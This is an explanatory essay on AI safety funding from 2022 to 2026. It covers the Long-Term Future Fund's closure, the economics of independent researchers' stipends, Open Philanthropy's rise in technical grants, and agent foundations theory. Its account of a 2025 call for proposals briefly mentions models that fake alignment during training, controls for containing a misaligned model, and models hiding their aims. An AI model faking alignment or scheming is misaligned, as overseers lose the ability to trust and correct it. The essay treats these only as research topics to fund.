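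### Why the fund closed with money in the bank

In December 2024 Linch publicly argued for keeping the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) going. He wrote that it was the most obvious place to apply for funding for a significant fraction of technical AI safety research, and sometimes the only one. Most large funders would not consider grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, and others accepted applications only at certain times or only on chosen topics. More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the LTFF. He estimated that such a fund needed well over $1 million a year to be useful, since $1 million pays about ten people for a year. As early as January 2022, people had seriously discussed closing the LTFF and handing its work to others, but many of the proposed replacements had never appeared.

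EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026, the same day it launched a successor, the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In the announcement, a colleague speaking for the outgoing managers gave reasons for the closure that had little to do with the fund's income, but stressed that the others might disagree in places.

One reason for the closure was that other funders had arrived. In 2017 few organisations made AI safety grants, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy, and staff at AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars. The managers also thought they had better uses for their time. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together. The colleague doubted that the field's main problem was a lack of time to read applications. The colleague thought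 that people develop better judgement by doing research or building organisations, and that the field most needed people who could spot neglected ideas and act on them quickly.

The last reason was legal caution at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which EA Funds had become part of. Some of the grants that most excited the managers were also the hardest for the Centre to handle. Grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to political advocacy took extra time and carried legal or reputational risks. The colleague had begun to avoid applications the Centre would find hard to process. They called the Centre's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

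The argument about other funders is the weakest of these, because EA Funds started a new fund for much the same work. At its launch, EA Funds wrote that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders still don't make grants that small. The managers' wish to do something else and to escape the legal constraints explains the closure better. EA Funds retired the name because it thought the LTFF's reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions.

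The fund had about $3.7 million left, enough for roughly eight months of grants at the 2024 rate and nearly four times its reserve in July 2023. The managers decided to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $900,000 to the successor. A commenter approved of the plan but pointed out that in such a small field, much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it.

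EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the fund no longer takes applications or donations. The closure also left ordinary donors with fewer trusted options. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the charity, which advises donors, had relied on the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund to distribute donations for reducing catastrophic risks. The Emerging Challenges Fund was closing too. Giving What We Can would not extend its good opinion of the LTFF to a successor with a new team. Of the eight possible replacements it approached, only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for assessment. It planned to hold at least part of the donations it received from October 2026 onward until it had assessed more funds in early 2027.

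## What living on small grants did to independent researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) spent much of its money on stipends, which replaced a salary while someone did research or trained for it. Jeremy Gillen, for example, began a project on alignment in reinforcement learning at MATS, a mentored training programme, and received $40,000 in October 2022 to continue it for six months. Like Gillen, many applicants had a project in mind but no employer to pay for it.

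Bergal and colleagues list six-month stipends as different as $6,000 for someone who planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires and $65,000 for someone moving into technical safety work. To set the amount, a fund manager often estimated what the applicant would earn in a similar industry job in the same place and took 70 percent of it. If the request was close to that figure, the fund paid it in full. Otherwise the manager might change the amount, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Habryka wanted stipends high enough to keep good researchers from going straight into industry, but low enough to deter people who mainly wanted money with little supervision.

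Under this rule, which sets grants 30 percent below industry pay, $40,000 for six months corresponds to an industry salary of about $114,000 a year. But the researcher gave up more than 30 percent, because the stipend came without health insurance, an office or help with paperwork. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover such costs. By his estimate, $80,000 a year in grants is equivalent to a salary of about $57,000 to $67,000, or 50 to 58 percent of the industry salary.

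Tax explains less of the difference than one might expect. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes worked through his own tax situation during a public question session with the LTFF's managers in December 2020. In the United States the self-employed pay an extra tax, but an employee and an employer together pay about as much in payroll tax, and the self-employed can claim a deduction that employees can't. A funder therefore saves nothing by paying the researcher through an institution. But an independent researcher has to pay the employer's share out of the stipend, keep the grant separate from personal money and answer for any mistakes. A contributor to *More Centralisation* argued that bigger organisations can bear these legal risks better than individual grantees.

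### Waiting for a decision

Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of the LTFF's applicants received an answer within 29 days. The average over the fund's history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Asya Bergal gives both figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) and accepts a fair share of the blame for the delays. The managers generally worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week. Usually one manager handled each application and Bergal checked the result. In 2021 the fund had switched from three fixed rounds a year to accepting applications at any time, which suited applicants but left the managers with hundreds of separate deadlines. Each decision also became harder after FTX collapsed.

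One person who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund at the end of April 2023 had heard nothing four months later, despite sending two emails, and didn't know whether the application was among those on hold for lack of money. The fund apologised. By then, Bergal had rewritten the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadline and to advise them to apply elsewhere too.

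The founder of AI Safety Support, a charity that helped newcomers to the field, argues in *Uncommon career advice* that knowing when a funder will answer matters more than getting a fast answer. An applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. Publishing the average wait doesn't help much, since an applicant who has waited five days longer than average still doesn't know whether to send a reminder. Someone with a lease to renew also has to plan for a slow answer, even if most answers are quick.

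Renewal was uncertain too. Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, explained in the 2020 session that the bar tended to be higher for a second grant than for a first. The fund was willing to support people who would probably not succeed, but this made sense only if the managers stopped funding those who didn't. Many grants were also for a single project or a change of career, so the managers never expected to renew them.

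### Six paid months and a three-month wait

Suppose a researcher has a six-month stipend of $40,000, and each grant application takes two weeks to write, takes three months to be decided, and has a one-in-three chance of success. Suppose also that the researcher reapplies straight after a rejection and does no research in unpaid months.

To avoid a gap in funding, the researcher must apply three months into the grant, with only three months of results to show. One time in three, the new stipend starts as the old one ends. Otherwise the researcher keeps applying and needs, on average, three more attempts, which take nine months. Across both outcomes, six paid months are followed by an average of six unpaid ones, so in a year the researcher earns $40,000 instead of $80,000 and does about five and a half months of research.

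| Situation | Average unpaid months between stipends | Average income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every stipend follows the last without a gap | 0 | $80,000 |
| Researcher applies three months into the grant | 6 | $40,000 |
| Researcher waits for full results and applies when the grant ends | 9 | $32,000 |
| Decisions take one month, and researcher applies five months into the grant | 2 | $60,000 |
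| Researcher applies three months in, with a one-in-five chance | 12 | $26,700 |

If the chance of success stays the same, cutting the wait from three months to one is worth $20,000 a year to the researcher and takes only the fund managers' time. Shorter grants would spread the same money over more people but make the timing worse. A researcher with a three-month stipend and a three-month wait would have to reapply on the first day of the grant.

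In practice, few people would keep applying for a year. If everyone in this example gave up after one rejection, a third would complete one year of research and about 4 percent would complete two.

The three-month wait is longer than most LTFF applicants faced. The one-in-three chance is slightly below the fund's 37 percent acceptance rate for all applications up to April 2023, but well above the 19 percent rate over the following 11 months. The rate for renewals may have been higher or lower. Researchers could also limit the effect of funding gaps by applying to several funders at once, living on savings or taking contract work.

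One former MATS participant, who had applied for years to safety jobs compatible with personal constraints, told MATS that working on short-term grants was "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another called independent research gruelling and lonesome. Abram Demski, a more senior researcher whose team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed in 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that grant applications and job hunting had taken up research time. Some of these problems predate the funding shortage. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn), a researcher who gave up after a four-year attempt, partly funded by a grant in 2019 and 2020, called funding the main requirement for independent work.

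### More trained researchers than jobs

The LTFF had helped create the demand for grants that it could not meet in 2023. It gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, and that December it gave $72,500 for participants' stipends at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams work part-time on a research project. People who finished such programmes without finding a job often applied for a stipend. Training takes months, so people who had started before FTX failed were applying for grants afterwards.

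Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the evaluations organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that the field had plenty of capable people but too few organisations to employ them. He thought the applicants in Apollo's own hiring round could have staffed a handful of new ones. He guessed that candidates outnumbered places by about 2 to 1 if he counted only people who could contribute within a month, and by 20 to 1 if he counted everyone who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring. He had no solid method for these figures, and as the founder of a new organisation he had a stake in the conclusion.

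Hobbhahn saw independent research as a stopgap for a small group of people. He wrote that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, so the field was selecting for people who could live with insecurity. He blamed the shortage of organisations on the FTX collapse, a lack of people who could both run an organisation and direct research, and funders who had grown cautious after earlier bets disappointed them. He suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, to cover pay, computing and an office.

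In 2024 the number of alignment jobs still lagged behind the number of people trained for them. In early to mid-2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46 percent of those alumni), 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS also followed up a group whose training it had extended in spring 2024. About five months later, a third were independent researchers and 6 percent worked at technical safety organisations.

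The situation later improved. In the 2025 alumni survey by MATS, most respondents said they worked at AI safety organisations. Of the 20 respondents whose latest programme ran between summer 2023 and spring 2024, 18 had received further funding after MATS, compared with 16 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth programmes. The more recent alumni had had less time to get a grant, but they may also have needed one less. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the survey probably overstates how well alumni did. Before its summer 2026 programme, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and reported that about 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but it didn't separate employees from people on grants. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in that programme, so getting into training had also become a bottleneck.

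Nobody has a reliable count of independent researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimates that 80 people, with a range of 15 to 150, fell into a category called "Other". The estimate comes from a hand-made list of people who had written on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, and did not belong to any organisation in the count. The category also includes MATS participants and graduate students, so the number of people living on personal grants was probably smaller, although the list leaves out anyone who didn't post on the forum.

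*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't count independent researchers separately, and any total for 2025 or 2026 is a guess. The analysis covers 620 full-time technical workers at 68 organisations, a few of which consist of one person, such as Byrnes. The MATS survey gives a rough minimum for 2024. About 21 respondents were independent, and if the alumni who didn't reply were similar, the first four programmes alone had produced about 45 independent researchers.

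The missing category also affects how much the field appears to have grown. The 2022 estimate of about 300 technical researchers includes the 80 "others". Organisations employed about 200 people in 2022 and 620 in 2025, so their research staff may have tripled rather than doubled, though the later list was also longer.

### Two programmes that ran short

AI Safety Support coached newcomers, ran a newsletter and handled money for small projects. In 2023 its founder announced an indefinite pause, citing burnout and a lack of funds. The money had run out while the founder was waiting for a decision from the LTFF. A few days after the announcement, the founder learned that the fund was also short of money and would already have rejected an application below its normal bar.

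That information might have saved the project. A few weeks earlier, a donor who could have funded a whole year had hesitated because the LTFF hadn't decided, and assumed the managers had found a problem. In fact, the silence meant the application was probably good enough. The founder thought the fund could have fixed this by writing to applicants more often, even if it couldn't decide faster. By the time of the announcement, the founder no longer wanted to run the project, even with full funding.

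AI Safety Camp also came close to ending. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) reported that the organisers were running the ninth edition without funds and had no savings left to do so again. That edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits. A private donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000, but the organisers would have to return the $7,000 unless they raised another $21,000.

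For $58,000, the next edition of AI Safety Camp could pay two organisers for four months to start the teams, but not to support them afterwards or evaluate the results. The normal version cost $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends of about $1,000 to $1,500 each. In Remmelt's (2025) appeal for the eleventh edition, *We don't want to post again*, stipends made up 76 percent of the full cost, and a commenter wondered whether they were worth it. Stipends are easy to cut, given that 30 percent of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 would have attended that programme for nothing, but cutting them favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

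The evidence about the camp's value is mixed. Arb Research, a consultancy the organisers had hired to assess it, found in preliminary work that the camp produced new safety researchers at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. A critic replied that the better applicants now went to MATS, that only two of the listed papers dated from 2022 or later, and that the number of new researchers is a poor measure of value because a few outstanding people do most of the valuable research. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, answered that it deliberately took people whom MATS would miss, and that some of them later got into MATS. The donor of the €5,000, who worked at Apollo, believed that four of the six people on its interpretability team had attended a camp. This is good evidence that the camp has found strong researchers, but not that they would have stayed out of the field without it.

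If Arb's range is right, producing a new researcher cost less than the $40,000 needed to pay one for the next six months. Funding more training without more jobs or stipends would therefore have left more researchers waiting for paid work.

AI Safety Camp survived. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded it $90,000 in 2025, plus $110,000 to match other donations. The camp then sought $126,000 for the basic costs of its twelfth edition, with up to $90,000 of the match still available until 31 March 2026. The grants went through Ashgro, a charity that AI Safety Support's founder had set up after the pause.

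### Would organisations use the money better?

In 2020, Gleave was happy to support people who were not quite ready for a job but probably would be within a few years. But he did not want a large part of the field to work alone for long, because organisations provide structure and mentoring. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

MATS alumni's ratings support him. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent called mentoring the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers. Someone working alone on a stipend may have neither. Feedback is also a problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving the AI safety community. A former LTFF manager, who had left after FTX collapsed, was sceptical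 of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. An employer would notice within weeks if a project was making no progress, but a small fund might find out only at renewal.

In reply, Linsefors pointed out that the founders of the existing safety organisations had had no mentors in the field either. She added that entry-level jobs were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about a person's ability. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said that without programmes like it, junior researchers would move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would "still struggle to scale even with extra cash". If a grantmaker funds an organisation instead of a stipend, the organisation may be unable to hire anyone with the money.

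Organisations also cost more. By Hobbhahn's figure of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, a researcher in a new group costs between 1.25 and 3.75 times as much as one on a stipend of $80,000 a year. Mentoring and colleagues could easily make someone 25 percent more productive, but they are unlikely to make someone nearly four times as productive unless that person would otherwise produce nothing useful.

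Some researchers want to work alone. Wentworth's guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, warns readers that they will have to work out for themselves what to do and how to be useful, and says this is a big advantage for the right sort of person. Many people fresh from a training programme don't fit that description.

Linsefors also thought that a minority of researchers should be free of the pressures of universities and AI companies. Defenders of independent work add that people who join a company to work on safety sometimes end up making its models more capable. Three alumni of the early MATS programmes described their work as capabilities research, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic, but three people are too few to establish a trend. Even OpenAI has written that it wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches outside the leading companies.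 But "independent" here means independent of the companies, and a nonprofit or university can offer that along with colleagues. This argument therefore supports stipends only for ideas that no existing institution will pay someone to pursue.

Funding small groups can avoid part of the dispute. In March 2023, the LTFF gave four people from MATS $167,480 to continue a joint project for six months. That is about $42,000 each, almost the same as Gillen received to work alone.

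## Why the largest funder's technical grants fell and then rose

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy seemed to have made a large cut to its technical AI safety funding, which would mean fewer jobs in the field as well as fewer grants. Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which sorted public grants mostly by title, counted $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023, excluding grants for evaluations. It projected only $10.8 million for 2024, 83 percent less than in 2022. Evaluations made up 68 percent of the 2024 total.

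Max Nadeau, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that the count missed grants the funder had not yet published. He also defended the spending on evaluations, arguing that a test that reveals a dangerous ability can prompt a company to add safeguards. That is a good reason to fund evaluations, but evaluation grants don't pay researchers to develop better training methods.

*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) puts Open Philanthropy's technical commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million. About $25 million of this went to benchmarks for language model agents, which carry out tasks on their own. That leaves $25 million for everything else, about 60 percent less than in 2022. Barnes's figures imply a 2024 total of about $34 million, including $23 million for evaluations, so they are nearly right about evaluations but leave out more than half of the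 other money.

The 60 percent figure is rough. Open Philanthropy later gave its 2024 technical total as $46 million in one place and $40 million in another, which would make the fall 66 or 76 percent if $25 million of either total went to agent benchmarks. The $25 million left after subtracting those benchmarks may include other kinds of evaluations, and the database may lack some grants from 2022. Either problem would make the true fall larger.

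Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, gave a much lower figure for 2022. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants that year, and a similar amount in 2023 by October. Ajeya Cotra ran the technical grants at the time, so her estimate deserves some weight. If it is right, technical grants grew between 2022 and 2024, while grants for work other than benchmarks stayed level or fell somewhat.

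The most likely reason for the gap between $25 million and $62.1 million is that Barnes included grants from other teams. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, for example, pays for research training such as MATS. The funder's own total for 2024 is $46 million for technical research alone, but $168 million when security and the training and recruitment of researchers are included.

| Who counted, and what | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
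|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes: technical grants without evaluations | $62.1m | $43.4m | $10.8m (projected) | |
| Cotra: technical grants | about $25m | about $25m by October | | |
| The funder: technical grants, including benchmarks | | | $40m to $50m | $157m |
| The funder: technical grants, security and field-building | | | $168m | $351m |

Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment methods did not grow in the two years after 2022, whichever count is used for that year, while the number of people trying to do this research rose quickly. A researcher looking for a job in 2024 would have noticed this mismatch whether or not Open Philanthropy had made a large cut.

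Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar could explain the first part of the fall. Karnofsky had guessed that 55 percent of its earlier longtermist money would have met the new bar. That share of Barnes's $62.1 million is about $34 million, somewhat less than the 2023 total. But the bar had already risen by the start of 2023, so it doesn't explain why the total fell again in 2024.

### Too few grantmakers, and disappointing grants

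Berger wrote in March 2025 that the rate of technical spending had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now trying to catch up. Berger's two main reasons were that qualified senior staff had been hard to hire and that the results of past technical grants had been disappointing. Open Philanthropy had also been slow to see that more capable models were making technical research more useful.

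The staffing trouble went back several years. Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first, and by 2020 or 2021 it had a team of three under Nick Beckstead, with part-time help from Asya Bergal. In 2021 Dewey, Beckstead and Catherine Olsson left for other jobs. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants, such as those to Redwood Research, and Bergal handled smaller ones, but both later moved to other work. Cotra started making grants in the autumn of 2022, just before FTX failed. She was soon working full-time on emergency grants for people who had lost FTX money, so normal grantmaking resumed only in late January 2023.

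That October, Cotra was trying to hire and thought that with more staff the programme could easily at least double its grants. In 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety to replace her, but the search failed. Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024.

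A shortage of staff doesn't always reduce total funding. Cotra pointed out that technical giving was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, though fewer people were working on the grants. A small team can keep the total up by making large grants to organisations it already knows, but new groups and unfamiliar theories then get less funding.

The team's choices in 2024 are consistent with this. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy invited proposals for agent benchmarks in 2023, and about half of its technical money in 2024 went to them. For a team with little time, a call for proposals on one well-defined subject is easier to run than a search across all of alignment research. Governments and AI companies have since used some of the benchmarks to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics.

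The best evidence that staffing limited grantmaking comes from the team's later growth. Jake Mendel, a former theory researcher who joined in late 2024, reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the team tripled its headcount over the following year and roughly tripled its grants, without any clear change in how much good each dollar did. If the extra staff had only been approving weaker applications, average quality should have dropped. But this is the team's judgement of its own grants, from a post meant to attract applicants. The funder had also decided to spend more and made approval easier in the same year, so hiring can't explain the whole increase.

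According to Mendel, Open Philanthropy had no other candidate left when it offered him the job. Few people who could succeed as researchers want to give up research for grantmaking. The funder could have lowered its hiring standard, and Mendel conceded that it might have struck the wrong balance. Pay was an obstacle too. The late-2025 job notice, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), listed a salary of about $126,000 to $287,000 a year, while some of the people the funder wanted could earn millions at an AI company. The team still had only three grantmakers then and was turning away promising proposals without fully investigating them.

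The effect of the disappointing grants is harder to judge because Berger did not name them. The two causes also overlap. A funder that expects little from technical research has less reason to hire quickly, and without experts it may miss the research that would change its mind. Neither cause was a lack of money, since Open Philanthropy's assets were already recovering.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

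Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and that it did not plan to enter new ones soon. The announcement did not list them. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, worked out a list while advising on a round of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, named four groups of work:

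- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on the moral status of digital minds and on the regulation of explosive economic growth
- the "rationality community", including MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure, its discussion site LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality
- outreach to high school students

MIRI is the only organisation on the list known mainly for alignment theory, but theory was also affected through Lightcone, which runs forums where many independent and theoretical researchers publish. Todd wrote that Lightcone faced a major shortfall. MIRI was under less immediate pressure because it had reserves.

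Todd places most agent foundations work among the projects that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its funding bar, rather than with the organisations that Good Ventures had decided not to support at all. A stronger proposal might clear the bar, but it would not help an organisation that Good Ventures had ruled out. Todd added that Open Philanthropy could be wrong about some of the projects it rejected.

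Dustin Moskovitz explained in a public discussion that each unusual grant took energy and attention to defend and could reduce his political influence, all of which he had less of to spare than money. He said he had cut areas where he lacked conviction and the likely trouble was greatest, and hoped other donors would fund them. Habryka, whose organisation was among those cut, replied that unusual subjects such as decision theory had helped draw donors like Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin to the field. If so, dropping these subjects could eventually reduce funding from other donors too.

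Todd estimated that organisations in the excluded or partly funded categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He also thought that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did. The fund gave out more than $19 million, exceeding its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but still could not fill all the funding gaps. Both estimates are informal, but it is hard to dispute that these organisations had access to less money and faced a higher bar, since more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures.

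The withdrawals can't explain most of the fall in technical grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $650 million in 2024 across all its causes, so the 5 percent limit on the withdrawals comes to about $33 million. That amount also includes funding withdrawn from conservative think tanks, high school programmes and several kinds of animal welfare work. Governance groups lost support too. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy and might move.

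In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was open again to work on digital minds, to more right-of-centre AI policy and to a few smaller areas, which it would consider case by case. The statement did not mention MIRI or the rationality groups. Open Philanthropy ended its fixed grants to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, in an earlier and separate decision.

### The $40 million call for proposals

Favaloro's team started its expansion in early 2025 with a public call for technical research, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The team set aside roughly $40 million to spend over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary and could expect an answer within two weeks. If the team was interested, it asked for a full proposal and tried to decide within about two months.

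The call listed 21 research areas and sorted them by priority.

| Priority | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Especially wanted | 8 | Experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training; tests of the controls meant to contain a misaligned model; uses of interpretability for practical tasks |
| Ordinary | 10 | Monitoring a model's internal activity; making models forget dangerous knowledge; theory of why trained models generalise as they do |
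| High bar | 3 | Conceptual work on AI risk; entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence; more transparent model designs |

Theoretical work was eligible, and one favoured area with a strong mathematical side concerned misbehaviour too rare to find by testing. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it, but the model might receive billions of inputs once people start using it. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that estimate such small probabilities from the structure of the model's internal activity.

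Researchers in agent foundations had more difficulty fitting their work into the list, because none of the 21 areas covered a general theory of agents. Such a proposal could go under conceptual work or new approaches to superintelligence, both of which had a high bar for funding, or it could fall outside the list and get lower priority. Anyone proposing a new approach also had to explain how it would avoid or reduce scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Grants to start a new institute faced a higher bar than other kinds of grant, whatever the subject.

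Yet Open Philanthropy also made a case for fundamental theory in the call itself. It expected many current safety techniques to fail on systems far more capable than people, and thought that trusting such systems would probably require a more principled theory of their behaviour. It also acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important, so an area could rank low because nobody on the staff could judge it.

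One of Mendel's fellow grantmakers confirmed this, writing that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel had improved those parts of the call, advised applicants and defended grants that the colleague didn't know the field well enough to defend. As a result, Mendel had funded dozens of projects in the two areas. Open Philanthropy's team thus relied more on each grantmaker's knowledge than the Long-Term Future Fund had.

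A critic outside the funder, who had spoken to it three times, came to a similar view. The critic thought Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called, could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood the arguments for it. The critic also thought that one grantmaker who was convinced of those arguments and could persuade others might double the money going to the best of this work. The critic sent the funder the names of about ten possible grantmakers, but many of them did not want to give up research and would have preferred a regranting programme. This is one person's opinion, and a grantmaker can understand an argument for theoretical work and still reject it, but the colleague's account of Mendel's effect makes the critic's explanation plausible.

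The call was also open to independent researchers. Grants would usually run from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay salaries for a project of six months to two years. A typical six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund, about $40,000, was below the usual minimum, though the team offered quick funding for computing costs. According to Mendel, the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on checking software mathematically. A grantmaker can create a new employer by enlarging a plan this way, but only for applicants whose ideas interest the grantmaker.

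### From $46 million to more than $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants averaging less than $800,000 each. The $40 million planned for the call is a little over a third of the $111 million increase, so the team must have spent well over that budget, made many grants outside the call, or both.

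One grant accounts for a good part of the increase. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a September 2025 award of $28,675,000 from Coefficient Giving to the nonprofit FAR.AI, to expand its technical research team and start a fellowship programme and a governance team. The award covers three years, or about $9.6 million a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters, but Coefficient Giving's award makes up most of the total.

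According to the letter, the funder changed its mind because its staff concluded in early 2025 that better models had made experiments on safety more productive, and that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked useful ways to do research. This addresses the earlier disappointment with technical grants mainly for experimental work, since theorists whose work doesn't use current models gain little from their improvement.

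Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports total funding for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If these totals include all the technical grants, those grants grew by a factor of 3.4, while the rest grew by a factor of about 1.6. Technical research had lagged behind the rest of the programme but was catching up in 2025.

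The funder gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to a broader count of the grants it lists publicly under two of its funds. The person who compiled the count did not know how much the unpublished grants were worth. The count probably missed many grants, since it covers only 226 and the technical team alone made more than 200. One of the two funds also supports work on other catastrophic risks, which could make the total too high. The $400 million is best treated as a rough estimate of the funder's giving across the whole field, including governance.

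In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones. By autumn it expected to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff expected transformative AI sooner than before and wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors.

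The funder also changed how it approved grants. A typical grant now needed the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, received an initial $10 million to set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him.

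Most of the funder's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest in AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than all the funder's technical grants in 2025, and more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in its nine years. Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years. Such grants can cover several years of work, so research spending in 2026 will have grown less sharply than the total granted.

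Staff time remained the main limit on grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. Coefficient Giving still expected to turn down many good proposals so that its grantmakers could focus on the most important ones.

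## Agent foundations after MIRI ended its team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known employer in agent foundations, parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024, before Open Philanthropy's technical grants began to grow. Two of the field's central ideas, embedded agency and logical uncertainty, show what these researchers do and why a grantmaker may struggle to judge their work.

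### Agents inside the world, and guesses about mathematics

Most textbook theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. A chess program, for example, receives a position and returns a move, and no piece on the board can change the program. But a warehouse robot runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. A forklift can crush it, an engineer can copy it, and the robot might rewrite its own code. Agent foundations researchers call such a system an embedded agent. It can't hold a complete model of its world, because the model would have to fit inside a small part of that world.

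An embedded agent can go wrong even in a simple choice. Suppose a program that can read its own code must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of what each choice would bring, then takes the better one. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" counts as true.

If the program found a proof that the $5 note brings $5 and the $10 note brings nothing, it would take the $5, and both claims would then be true. So the claims are true if the program can prove them. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. The program can therefore find the proof, and if it does, it takes the $5. Every step of the reasoning is valid, but ordinary logic is the wrong tool for thinking about choices one will not make, and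 researchers have not agreed on a replacement.

Abram Demski's main research programme at MIRI was about when an agent that can change itself will keep the properties that made it safe. Copying the code is easy, but it is hard for the agent to trust a successor that may be more intelligent than itself and whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. People have the same problem when they build an AI system more capable than they are, and Demski hopes to find conditions for trust that cover both cases.

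Logical uncertainty is doubt about things that a reasoner could in principle work out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof. But if you don't have time to calculate a distant decimal digit of π, 10 percent is a sensible probability that it is a 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed the logical induction criterion, a standard for such guesses.

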